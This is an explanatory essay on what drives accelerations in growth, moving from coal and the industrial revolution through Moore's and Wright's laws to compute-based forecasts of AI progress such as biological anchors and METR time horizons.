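Before people used much coal, nearly all their energy came from plants. Wood heated houses and smelted iron, and crops fed the people and animals who did the work, so almost every kind of production needed land. The historian E. A. Wrigley regards the escape from this "organic economy" as necessary but not sufficient for the industrial revolution. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) describes his calculations that producing 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal used up 100,000 acres of woodland, and that by 1800 England's coal supplied as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country.

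Kenneth Pomeranz uses coal to explain why industry began in Europe and not in China. Britain's coal lay in the middle of one of the world's most dynamic economies, while China's lay in the north and northeast, far from its busiest regions on the southern coast.

To test the importance of coal, Fernihough and O'Rourke compared European cities near coalfields with cities further away, before and after the new coal-using technologies arrived. They compared populations because nobody has figures for the output of individual cities over such a long period. People may have found coal near cities because they looked there, so Fernihough and O'Rourke also used distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, which tend to contain coal and whose location people did not influence.

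The final version of Fernihough and O'Rourke's study, published in 2021, covers 2,180 cities between 1300 and 1900, according to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*. They report that being near coal made no difference to a city's growth before 1750, but that cities near coal grew substantially faster after that. The 2014 version attributes around 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900 to coal.

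The change after 1750 is convincing evidence that coal affected where industry grew. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because the study compares cities' growth rates. If coal attracted people and factories that would otherwise have gone to other cities, part of the difference reflects relocation rather than additional growth. City populations are also only a rough guide to income.

### Industry without coal

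Gregory Clark and David Jacks asked what would have happened to the British economy if Europe had had no coal. They assumed that Britain would have imported the same amount of energy as timber from the Baltic. Fernihough and O'Rourke report that the extra cost would have been at most 4% of national income, even in the 1860s. Since British output was growing by about 2% a year, that equals a delay of roughly two years. Economics Observatory calls the findings "admittedly speculative", and Clark and Jacks accept that Baltic timber would have been running short by the 1860s. But textile production had been transformed decades earlier, before energy was a serious constraint.

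The two sides partly answer different questions. Clark and Jacks estimate how much lower the level of income would have been up to a certain date, while Wrigley's claim is about whether growth could have continued. In Swan's model with land, freeing production from land raises the long-run growth rate, and a calculation based on fuel bills in the early decades would miss most of that gain. By 1870, according to another estimate that Fernihough and O'Rourke cite, the coal Britain burned each year contained enough energy to feed 850 million men. Timber probably could not have replaced it for much longer. Coal may therefore have mattered little for starting industrial growth but a great deal for sustaining it.

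The economic historian Joel Mokyr sees knowledge as the main driver of industrialisation. He argues that a shortage of coal would have led inventors to water power, peat or more efficient engines, but would not have stopped them inventing. Coal cost 100% to 150% more in Ireland than in Britain, yet Mokyr calculates that this raised the costs of most Irish industries by no more than 10%, which lower wages should have more than offset. If so, lack of coal does not explain why Ireland failed to industrialise. The Netherlands had peat and wind and could import coal by sea, but it industrialised later than Belgium.

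However, fuel may have been important even where the fuel bill was small. Between 1875 and 1884, the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of cotton it used. The bill was small because coal was cheap, and industries without cheap coal might have used very different methods.

Robert Allen's explanation gives relative prices a larger role. British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so inventors there had a reason to design machines that used a lot of coal to save a little labour. Suppose an early engine burns a ton of coal to do ten days' work, and ignore the price of the engine. It is profitable only where a ton of coal costs less than ten days' wages. If engineers then halve its fuel use, it becomes profitable wherever a ton costs less than twenty days' wages, which includes many more places. This explains why the same machines were profitable in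 Britain first and spread later. Adoption again depends on a trend crossing a threshold, but here the trend comes from within the economy, because people improve the machines by working on them.

### Permitting an acceleration and dating it

An outside condition can permit an acceleration without determining when it happens. If an acceleration needs both the condition and people who are able to make use of it, then

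start date = the later of (date the condition is in place, date people are ready)

The location of coal can help explain where industry grew. But coal was in the ground throughout human history, so its presence cannot explain why industry took off in the eighteenth century rather than earlier. The explanation for the timing must be whatever made people ready to use coal, such as the growth of knowledge that Mokyr emphasizes or the combination of high wages and better engines that Allen describes.

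People in the Near East seem to have been nearly ready to farm when the ice age ended, judging by the Natufian villages. If it had ended 5,000 years later, farming there would probably have started about 5,000 years later too.

The climate may have suited farming during the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. Some records suggest that the climate was stable for 10,000 years of that period, and the air contained more carbon dioxide than in the early Holocene. Yet nobody farmed, probably because people lacked the abilities that later humans had.

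It is less clear that the climate determined the timing where farming came thousands of years after the ice age. If people needed that time to learn, and could learn only in a stable climate, a later end to the ice age would have delayed farming there too. If they lacked suitable plants or had little reason to change, a later end might have made no difference.

The evidence for climate does not completely rule out a role for the size of the economy. Warm periods have come about 100,000 years apart, which is less than half the doubling time that Hanson fitted to the foraging economy. Size could therefore have determined which warm period farming began in, and climate could have determined when it began within that period. But then unconnected regions would have had to reach the necessary size at nearly the same time. At Hanson's average pace, a region half as densely populated as another would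 be more than 200,000 years behind, yet the known origins of farming all fall within about 7,000 years.

For industry, neither side in the coal debate identifies an outside event around 1750 comparable to the end of the ice age. The trend in factory technology in Hansen and Prescott's model would set the date from outside the economy, but only because the model assumes that trend. The better-supported explanations involve knowledge and prices, both of which depend partly on the economy itself.

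## Telling the passage of time from the effect of production

World history has only two accelerations to study, and each has several possible causes. Individual technologies provide a better test of whether progress is exogenous, because there are dozens of cases, often with yearly figures for cost and production. The two main hypotheses are the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls with calendar time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls with the number of units ever made.

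### Two laws that fit the same data

If y is the cost of one unit after inflation and t is the date, Moore's law is

y = B · exp(−m·t)

The rate m is constant, and nothing that producers do can change it. Theodore Wright proposed the alternative in 1936 after studying aircraft production. If x is cumulative production, then

y = B · x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Wright found that costs fell by about 20% per doubling, which makes w about 0.32. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing, but cumulative production may also be a proxy for research, better machines and anything else that grows with it.

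Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production is x = A·exp(g·t), substituting it into Wright's law gives Moore's law, with

w = m / g

Suppose production grows by 20% a year and cost falls by 10% a year. After a while cumulative production also grows by 20% a year, so

w = −ln 0.9 / ln 1.2 = 0.105 / 0.182 = 0.58

Cumulative production then doubles every 3.8 years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 33%. After ten years, cumulative production is 6.2 times as large and the cost is 35% of what it was, whichever law we use.

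Mixtures of the two laws fit equally well. If time lowers cost at rate a and experience lowers it with exponent b, any pair of numbers for which

a + 0.182·b = 0.105

matches the data perfectly. Time could account for everything, nothing or half, and more years of the same growth would not help us choose.

Fluctuations in production give only limited help in separating its effect from that of time, because cumulative production still looks very much like a steady time trend. One year's output is only a small part of the cumulative total, so the total grows much more smoothly than production does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the typical fluctuation in the total's growth rate is about √tanh(g/2) times the fluctuation in the growth rate of production. In the example above, swings of 10 percentage points in production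 growth become swings of about 3 points in the growth of cumulative production. In nearly four decades of data on aluminium, swings of 26 points shrink to 4.

### How learning curves exaggerate learning

Most studies of learning compare cost with cumulative production and leave out the time trend. The economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 why this usually exaggerates the effect of learning. If solar panels get cheaper because of advances in another industry, people buy more of them. Cost then falls as cumulative production rises, as Wright's law predicts, even if manufacturers learned nothing from making panels.

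Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out Nordhaus's model with two equations. Cost depends on both time and experience, and demand depends on cost:

y = c · x^(−b) · exp(−a·t)

production = D · y^(−ε) · exp(d·t)

Here ε is the percentage by which demand rises when cost falls by 1%, and d is the rate at which demand would grow anyway. If production grows exponentially, someone who ignores the time trend will estimate a learning exponent of

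w = (a + b·d) / (a·ε + d)

The estimated exponent equals the true exponent b only if a is zero. If b is 0.1, doubling experience really cuts cost by 7%. But if a and d are both 5% a year and ε is 1, the estimated exponent is 0.55, and each doubling appears to cut cost by 32%. If there is no learning and demand responds only to price, the formula gives 1/ε, because the supposed learning curve is then the demand curve with its axes swapped.

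Experience and time rise together, so adding a time trend to the analysis may not separate their effects. Lafond and colleagues report that adding the trend often changed the estimated learning exponent in Nordhaus's data by more than a factor of ten. They also describe a simulation by Peter Thompson in which cost depended only on time and random disturbances, but the standard method still found an effect of experience.

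### Which law forecasts better?

Another approach is to test which law forecasts better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from beer and chemicals to transistors. For each year in each series, they fitted several formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs, which produced 37,745 forecast errors.

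The measure of error is the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost. Its square root starts at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the formula, and grows by 0.024 to 0.028 for each further year ahead. A typical ten-year forecast is therefore off by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.7. Wright's law did best overall, with Moore's law close behind. The difference in how fast their errors grew was borderline statistically significant, and errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

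Nagy and colleagues tried a formula that combined time and cumulative production, as Nordhaus had suggested. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. We would expect this if the data cannot separate the effects of time and production, because the fitted split between them would then be largely arbitrary and would produce bad forecasts as soon as production growth changed.

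Lafond, Bailey and colleagues ran a similar contest with 51 products, and also worked out how large the errors should be. They built on Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who had treated Moore's law as a steady trend with random shocks that accumulate, and tested it on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

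where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is now the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. For solar panels K is about 0.15. With 40 years of changes to learn from, a typical ten-year error is a factor of 1.7, and with only five it is 2.3. If production grows at a constant rate, the formula for Wright's law is exactly the same.

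In the contest, each forecast used five yearly changes and extended up to 20 years ahead. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law forecast slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. For solar panels, the fitted laws implied almost identical cost declines of 12.09% and 12.13% a year in logarithms, if production kept growing at its past rate.

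Both comparisons also gave Wright's law an unfair advantage by using the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Its small lead is therefore little reason to prefer it for predicting costs at a given date.

The products whose production fluctuated most should be the most informative. The four most volatile in the data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues give mixed results. Wright's law leaves about a quarter less variation unexplained than Moore's law for titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, but Moore's law leaves about a tenth less for laser diodes. The two laws are nearly tied for magnesium and wind turbines.

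Other researchers have reached firmer conclusions on both sides. Stephan Alberth found in 2008 that experience forecast costs far better than time did. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, favour time, partly because technologies kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. This is evidence against a strict link between patenting and progress, but patents measure inventive effort rather than production. A better argument for time is that some technologies improve a good deal before anyone sells them, when there is little production to learn from.

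Both laws can fail at once. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the cost of building American coal plants fell until 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls explain part of the rise. Neither law can explain the reversal, because time and cumulative production only ever increase. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews tests on six energy technologies in which both laws and the experts tended to predict slower cost declines than occurred.

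### The Second World War as an experiment

To separate the effect of time from that of experience, researchers need a period when something other than price determined demand and production did not simply grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of the war, not because weapons had become cheaper. In 1940, price was one of 12 criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 there were only three, with speed of delivery first, and price was not among them.

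Production then levelled off or fell as military needs changed. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. Monthly output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. This suggests that the savings did not depend on high current output. It does not show whether they came from experience or time, since both were still increasing.

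The study therefore combines many products with different production histories, from three sources:

- 152 monthly series on the hours of labour needed to make aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 series from Ford's archives
- the unit costs of 523 military products at two dates, one early and one late in the war, partly from a formerly classified handbook
- ten monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches

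Factories had made some of these products before the war, so the researchers estimated this earlier experience for the second and third sources. For example, factories built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so the researchers credited each aircraft model with earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime production.

The main analysis compares changes in cost with changes in experience:

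change in ln(cost) = −a − b · change in ln(cumulative production) + random error

In the equation, the time effect a accounts for cost falling even when experience barely grows, and the experience effect b accounts for cost falling faster when experience grows faster.

| Data | Total fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience | Fall per month due to time | Time's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
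| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

The three shares average close to half. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, describes the two contributions as roughly similar. Once the analysis included time and experience, the current level of production made almost no difference.

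The learning exponent varied greatly among the 118 labour series long enough to analyse separately, though some of this variation is noise. The main analysis leaves out contract prices for clothing and other common goods, which rose during the war. For medical and chemical supplies, adding a time trend reversed the sign of the estimated effect of experience.

The labour data give the most stable results, but they come mostly from aircraft, which were improving unusually fast. Factories also installed more machinery, which saves labour without necessarily reducing total cost by as much. The contract data are weaker, with neither time nor experience having a statistically significant effect in the version shown in the table. The effect of experience disappears if each branch can have its own time trend. Even in wartime, time and experience were fairly closely correlated (0.59 to 0.86 in the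 three datasets). Different assumptions about earlier experience often give time a larger role, but raising its share above about 70% requires implausible assumptions.

The study had no monthly figures for research spending on each product, so it could not measure how much of either effect came from research. Most factories were also mass-producing fixed designs, whereas many technologies today improve through successive designs.

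It is also unclear what the time trend represents. In the labour data, it is a fall of about 23% a year in the hours needed per unit. That is far too fast for ordinary technical progress across the economy, and the war effort probably contributed through new machinery, government research and methods that spread between factories. The researchers tested for such spillovers by adding total war production to the analysis, but found no consistent effect. Still, the time trend covers everything unrelated to a product's own production history, which can include improvements that came from elsewhere in the economy.

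In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) raises a different doubt, about whether accumulated experience was what mattered. The study uses shifts in military demand between types of aircraft to isolate the effect of demand on productivity in wartime aircraft plants. In preliminary results from 2021, each 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about 0.2%. But the gains came mainly in plants that were short of capacity, which responded by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism. This supports the view that demand can speed up progress, but it also suggests that the same order would raise productivity less in a plant with spare capacity, a difference that Wright's law does not allow for.

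### Batteries and solar panels

*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies a more recent case, electric-car batteries, using data on car sales, prices and battery suppliers in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Battery makers do not publish their costs, so the researchers inferred them from car prices with a model of how the firms compete. A Chinese policy helped them separate the effect of experience from that of time. From 2016, China subsidised only cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers, which suddenly gave those firms more production experience than their foreign rivals.

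According to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, production experience accounted for 42% of the fall in battery costs and industry-wide technical progress for 34%. Changes in battery chemistry, input costs and economies of scale explain the rest. Experience makes up about 55% of the first two factors combined, close to the wartime result. Each doubling of a supplier's production cut its costs by 9.2%, or by 7.5% in another version of the study. These figures depend on the model being right about how firms set prices, but it is encouraging that such a different industry and method give a similar split.

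Evidence on solar power also points both ways. An MIT study reported in PV Tech's *Study reveals broad origins of key cost-cutting PV innovations* (2025) traced many of the past 50 years' cost reductions to innovations from outside the solar industry. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026), in *Ray of Hope?*, conclude that China's subsidies set off innovation and learning that greatly lowered solar costs worldwide, but Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, attribute only about 0.05% of the overall decline to China. The disagreement may be partly about what to measure. Solar investment costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1975, so most of the fall in dollars came in the early decades, before China became a large producer.

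### What extra production would achieve

The two laws have very different implications for anyone who can influence production. Take the earlier example, in which production has grown by 20% a year and cost has fallen by 10% a year. Suppose the technology will change the economy once its cost has fallen to a tenth of today's level. The table shows how many years that fall would take if production growth changed now. The middle column shows the case in which time and experience have each caused half of the past decline in cost.

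| Future growth of production | Moore's law | Half time, half experience | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 years | 33 years | 317 years |
| 10% a year | 22 years | 27 years | 36 years |
| 20% a year, as before | 22 years | 22 years | 22 years |
| 40% a year | 22 years | 16 years | 13 years |

Under Moore's law, a government that buys more of the technology gets more units but doesn't speed up progress, and if it can wait, it may do better to buy later at a lower price. Under Wright's law, buying more now means the technology crosses the threshold sooner. Lower costs also attract more buyers, whose purchases lower costs further. In the battery model, subsidies alone would have raised electric-car sales by 28% and learning alone by 95%, but together they raised sales by 204%.

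If production stops growing, the delay is nearly three centuries under pure Wright's law, but only 11 years if half of the progress comes from the passage of time. The wartime and battery studies support a roughly even split on average, but products vary too much for a forecaster to assume one for any particular technology.

Even under Wright's law, a technology's progress depends on how many units of it people have made, not on how many times the world economy has doubled. Solar production has doubled far more often than gross world product. A recession would delay cheaper panels only if it led people to make fewer panels, and a subsidy could offset that.

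Solar power may soon provide a clearer test. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Forecasts from the two laws will then diverge. Solar electricity in 2050 would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible paths for future production. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, so even a marked slowdown in solar production might not quickly show which law is more accurate.

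## Computing power as the driver of AI progress

Researchers study solar panels and batteries to learn what makes a technology cheaper. AI forecasters often go a step further and use the falling price of one technology, computing, to predict when another, AI, will arrive. In the simplest forecasts, they assume that machines will match human intelligence once developers can afford enough compute, and that the price of compute follows an outside trend such as Moore's law.

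### Waiting for brain-sized computers

The roboticist Hans Moravec defended this view for decades. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he described the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". To estimate how much computing power they would need, he started with the retina, which seems to detect edges and motion at a million points ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

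The estimate and the date both changed over the years, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounted:

| When Moravec made the forecast | Operations per second for a whole brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
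| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that could do more than 10 trillion operations a second. This was enough to match a whole brain by the mid-1980s estimate, but nobody knew how to make the machine think like one. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had long held that computers were already fast enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs.

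Moravec's better evidence is that AI stalled while researchers' computers were not getting faster. Computing got steadily cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but the machines AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions a second because funding fell as fast as prices. Researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, when the United States was spending heavily after Sputnik, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Computer chess was prestigious enough that its researchers kept getting large machines, and it improved throughout. When other researchers' machines also became faster in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances and computers began to recognise speech.

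This counts against calendar time as the driver, and also against the price of computing on its own. What researchers can use is

compute = spending / price

so its growth rate is the growth rate of spending plus the rate at which prices fall. A forecast needs a theory of both.

Ray Kurzweil's model of accelerating knowledge includes both. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed that the power V of a computer at a given price is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. This knowledge grows with the total amount of computing, which is V times N, the amount spent on it:

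V = c1 · W

dW/dt = c2 · N · V

The growth rate of knowledge is therefore c1·c2·N. If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth *rate* of knowledge. (The solution printed in the essay grows more slowly than this, but the curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers has the right form.)

Sandberg objects that computing should not come from outside this model, and his objection applies to N, the spending on computing. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, W, then knowledge would follow the same equation as population in Kremer's model and become infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil's essay rules this out by assuming that spending grows exponentially regardless of W, but gives no reason for that assumption.

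Kurzweil estimated the computing power of one brain at 20,000 trillion calculations a second. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much around 2023. If the brain needs a hundred times as much, the date is only about six years later. But Kurzweil also called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come from studying the brain. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, Kurzweil told O'Keefe (2013) that a working artificial brain would exist in 2029. That forecast depends on a separate judgement about software, since the hardware curve gives only the earliest possible date.

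### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a cheap computer could run something like a brain. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a model that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, because the model has to process a huge amount of data.

Nobody knew how much compute this would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, called anchors. A summary by the research group Epoch AI gives their weights and typical values, in arithmetic operations with the algorithms of 2020:

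| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 15% | 10^32 |
| A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| A brain-sized network, tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| A brain-sized network, tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10^37 |
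| Everything that nervous systems have computed since they evolved | 10% | 10^41 |

The last 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Three outside trends then determined when developers could afford each amount. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050.

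Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the forecasts for price and spending were roughly right, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. The forecast for algorithms was badly wrong. Algorithmic efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%, which over ten years compounds to a 59,000-fold gain instead of a 14-fold one.

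Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on that goal as directly as on a benchmark. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and image recognition was an easy one.

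Effective compute is the combined effect of compute and algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten, but it grew 10.7-fold. Going from the 10^23 operations that trained GPT-3 in 2020 to 10^35 takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Putting the newer figures into a later version of the model gives a date around 2030. The anchors remain unproven, but an error in one trend that the model takes as given moved the forecast by a decade or two.

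### Deriving the effect of a compute slowdown

A more recent approach forecasts a measurable quantity, the time horizon of AI systems, instead of relying on comparisons with the brain. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers time human experts on the tasks, then fit a curve for how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

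From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what happens to the trend if compute stops growing as fast. In their model, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of algorithms. If A doubles, developers get the same result from half the compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

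dA/dt = q · A^(1−β) · E^λ

This is Jones's research equation with experiments in place of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. As in Jones's model, the long-run growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the input:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithms would approach this rate within months, because compute has been growing so quickly. They also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of all research and development (R&D) compute, so both grow at the same rate g. If 1% more effective compute raises the time horizon by γ percent, then

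growth rate of Y = γ · (growth rate of C + growth rate of A) = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

As long as γ is constant, only g can change on the right side of the equation. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, increasing the time horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues infer from the steady growth rates of compute and the time horizon that γ is constant. This inference has the same weakness as fitting Wright's law to steadily growing production. When compute rises exponentially, a model in which the horizon depends partly on the date fits just as well.

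They therefore looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within these families, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The estimated γ is 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. This is decent evidence for the first equation, although most of the horizons came from benchmark scores rather than METR's tasks. The comparison does not test whether algorithms depend on experiments.

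Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on the spending plans of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Under these plans, compute would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

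A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress they require happens after it begins. If the growth rate halves in 2028, a system expected in 2029 under the old trend arrives one year late, but one expected in 2032 arrives four years late. The delays also grow if extra compute brings gradually smaller gains, for which the two model families provide weak evidence. Under that assumption, the milestone for one-week tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

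These delays depend on an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. Only compute limits algorithmic progress in their model, so AI systems that do research cannot speed it up without more compute for experiments. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware.

### Are algorithms a separate driver?

Cotra treated algorithmic progress as a separate exogenous trend, whereas Whitfill and colleagues model it as a consequence of compute. The difference matters little while compute grows at its old rate, but it matters a great deal if that rate changes.

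By their estimate, algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year. With γ at 0.45, a seven-month doubling time then implies that training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year. The table shows the doubling time of the time horizon under each view if the growth of compute changes:

| Yearly growth of compute | Algorithms improve on their own | Algorithms depend on experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9-fold, as before | 7 months | 7 months |
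| 2-fold (half the growth rate) | 9 months | 14 months |
| None | 14 months | Growth keeps slowing |

Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress are fairly close to each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues fits this range, although its margin of error spans about 2-fold to 37-fold progress a year. But these estimates don't show what caused the progress, since compute for experiments was growing rapidly at the same time.

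How developers use their compute is more informative. Based on figures for OpenAI in 2024, when most R&D compute went to experiments, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training uses only about a tenth of it. A company probably wouldn't use that much compute on experiments if good ideas were enough to make progress.

Researchers presumably matter too. When Whitfill and colleagues add them to the model and give them about two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms, halving compute growth still lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. Adding researchers changes the result little because OpenAI's staff has grown by 60% a year, much more slowly than its compute. Counting AI systems as research staff could change the result considerably.

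The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company gave METR access to data on unreleased models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. In the growth model's terms, algorithms must have improved faster.

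METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, software improves 2.1 times as fast when compute stays the same and four times as fast when compute for experiments also quadruples. Accounting for such an increase in compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up to less than half.

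Tadepalli infers this expansion from the company's incentives, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, algorithmic progress seems to depend on both compute and research labour, so a forecast that treats it as an independent trend and extends it unchanged through a compute slowdown is likely to be too optimistic.

### Has progress sped up since 2024?

The steady seven-month doubling, one of the two facts behind the compute model, no longer describes recent years well. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using more long tasks, in which the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the older set of tasks. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, with data up to April 2026, reports METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

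The individual results show the same change. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The time horizon doubled about every 6.3 months between the first two models and every 3.4 months between the last two. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, but even at 5 hours the second doubling time would be less than five months.

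Lee warns that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Since May 2026 METR has labelled results above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks are too easy for the best systems. However, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, with growth two to three times as fast after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

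The acceleration probably happened, at least for tasks with answers that are easy to check, but it may not have happened for ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

The growth rate of training compute shows no matching change. Whitfill and colleagues cite growth of 4- to 5-fold a year, and Astral Codex Ten's retrospective gives a more recent figure of 3.6-fold. If compute kept growing at about the same rate while the growth rate of the time horizon doubled, the two growth rates are not proportional, at least over a period when a new method arrived.

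The compute model could be defended on the grounds that it counts compute for training and experiments but not the compute a system uses when it answers, which reasoning models increased. If so, 2024 brought a new use for compute, and the faster growth may fade once developers have exploited it. Todd similarly suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the large improvement in Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that followed Opus 4.6, may have come from an increase in training compute that the company cannot keep repeating.

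The size of the later speed-up at Anthropic is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR itself cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow.

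### What limits the growth of compute

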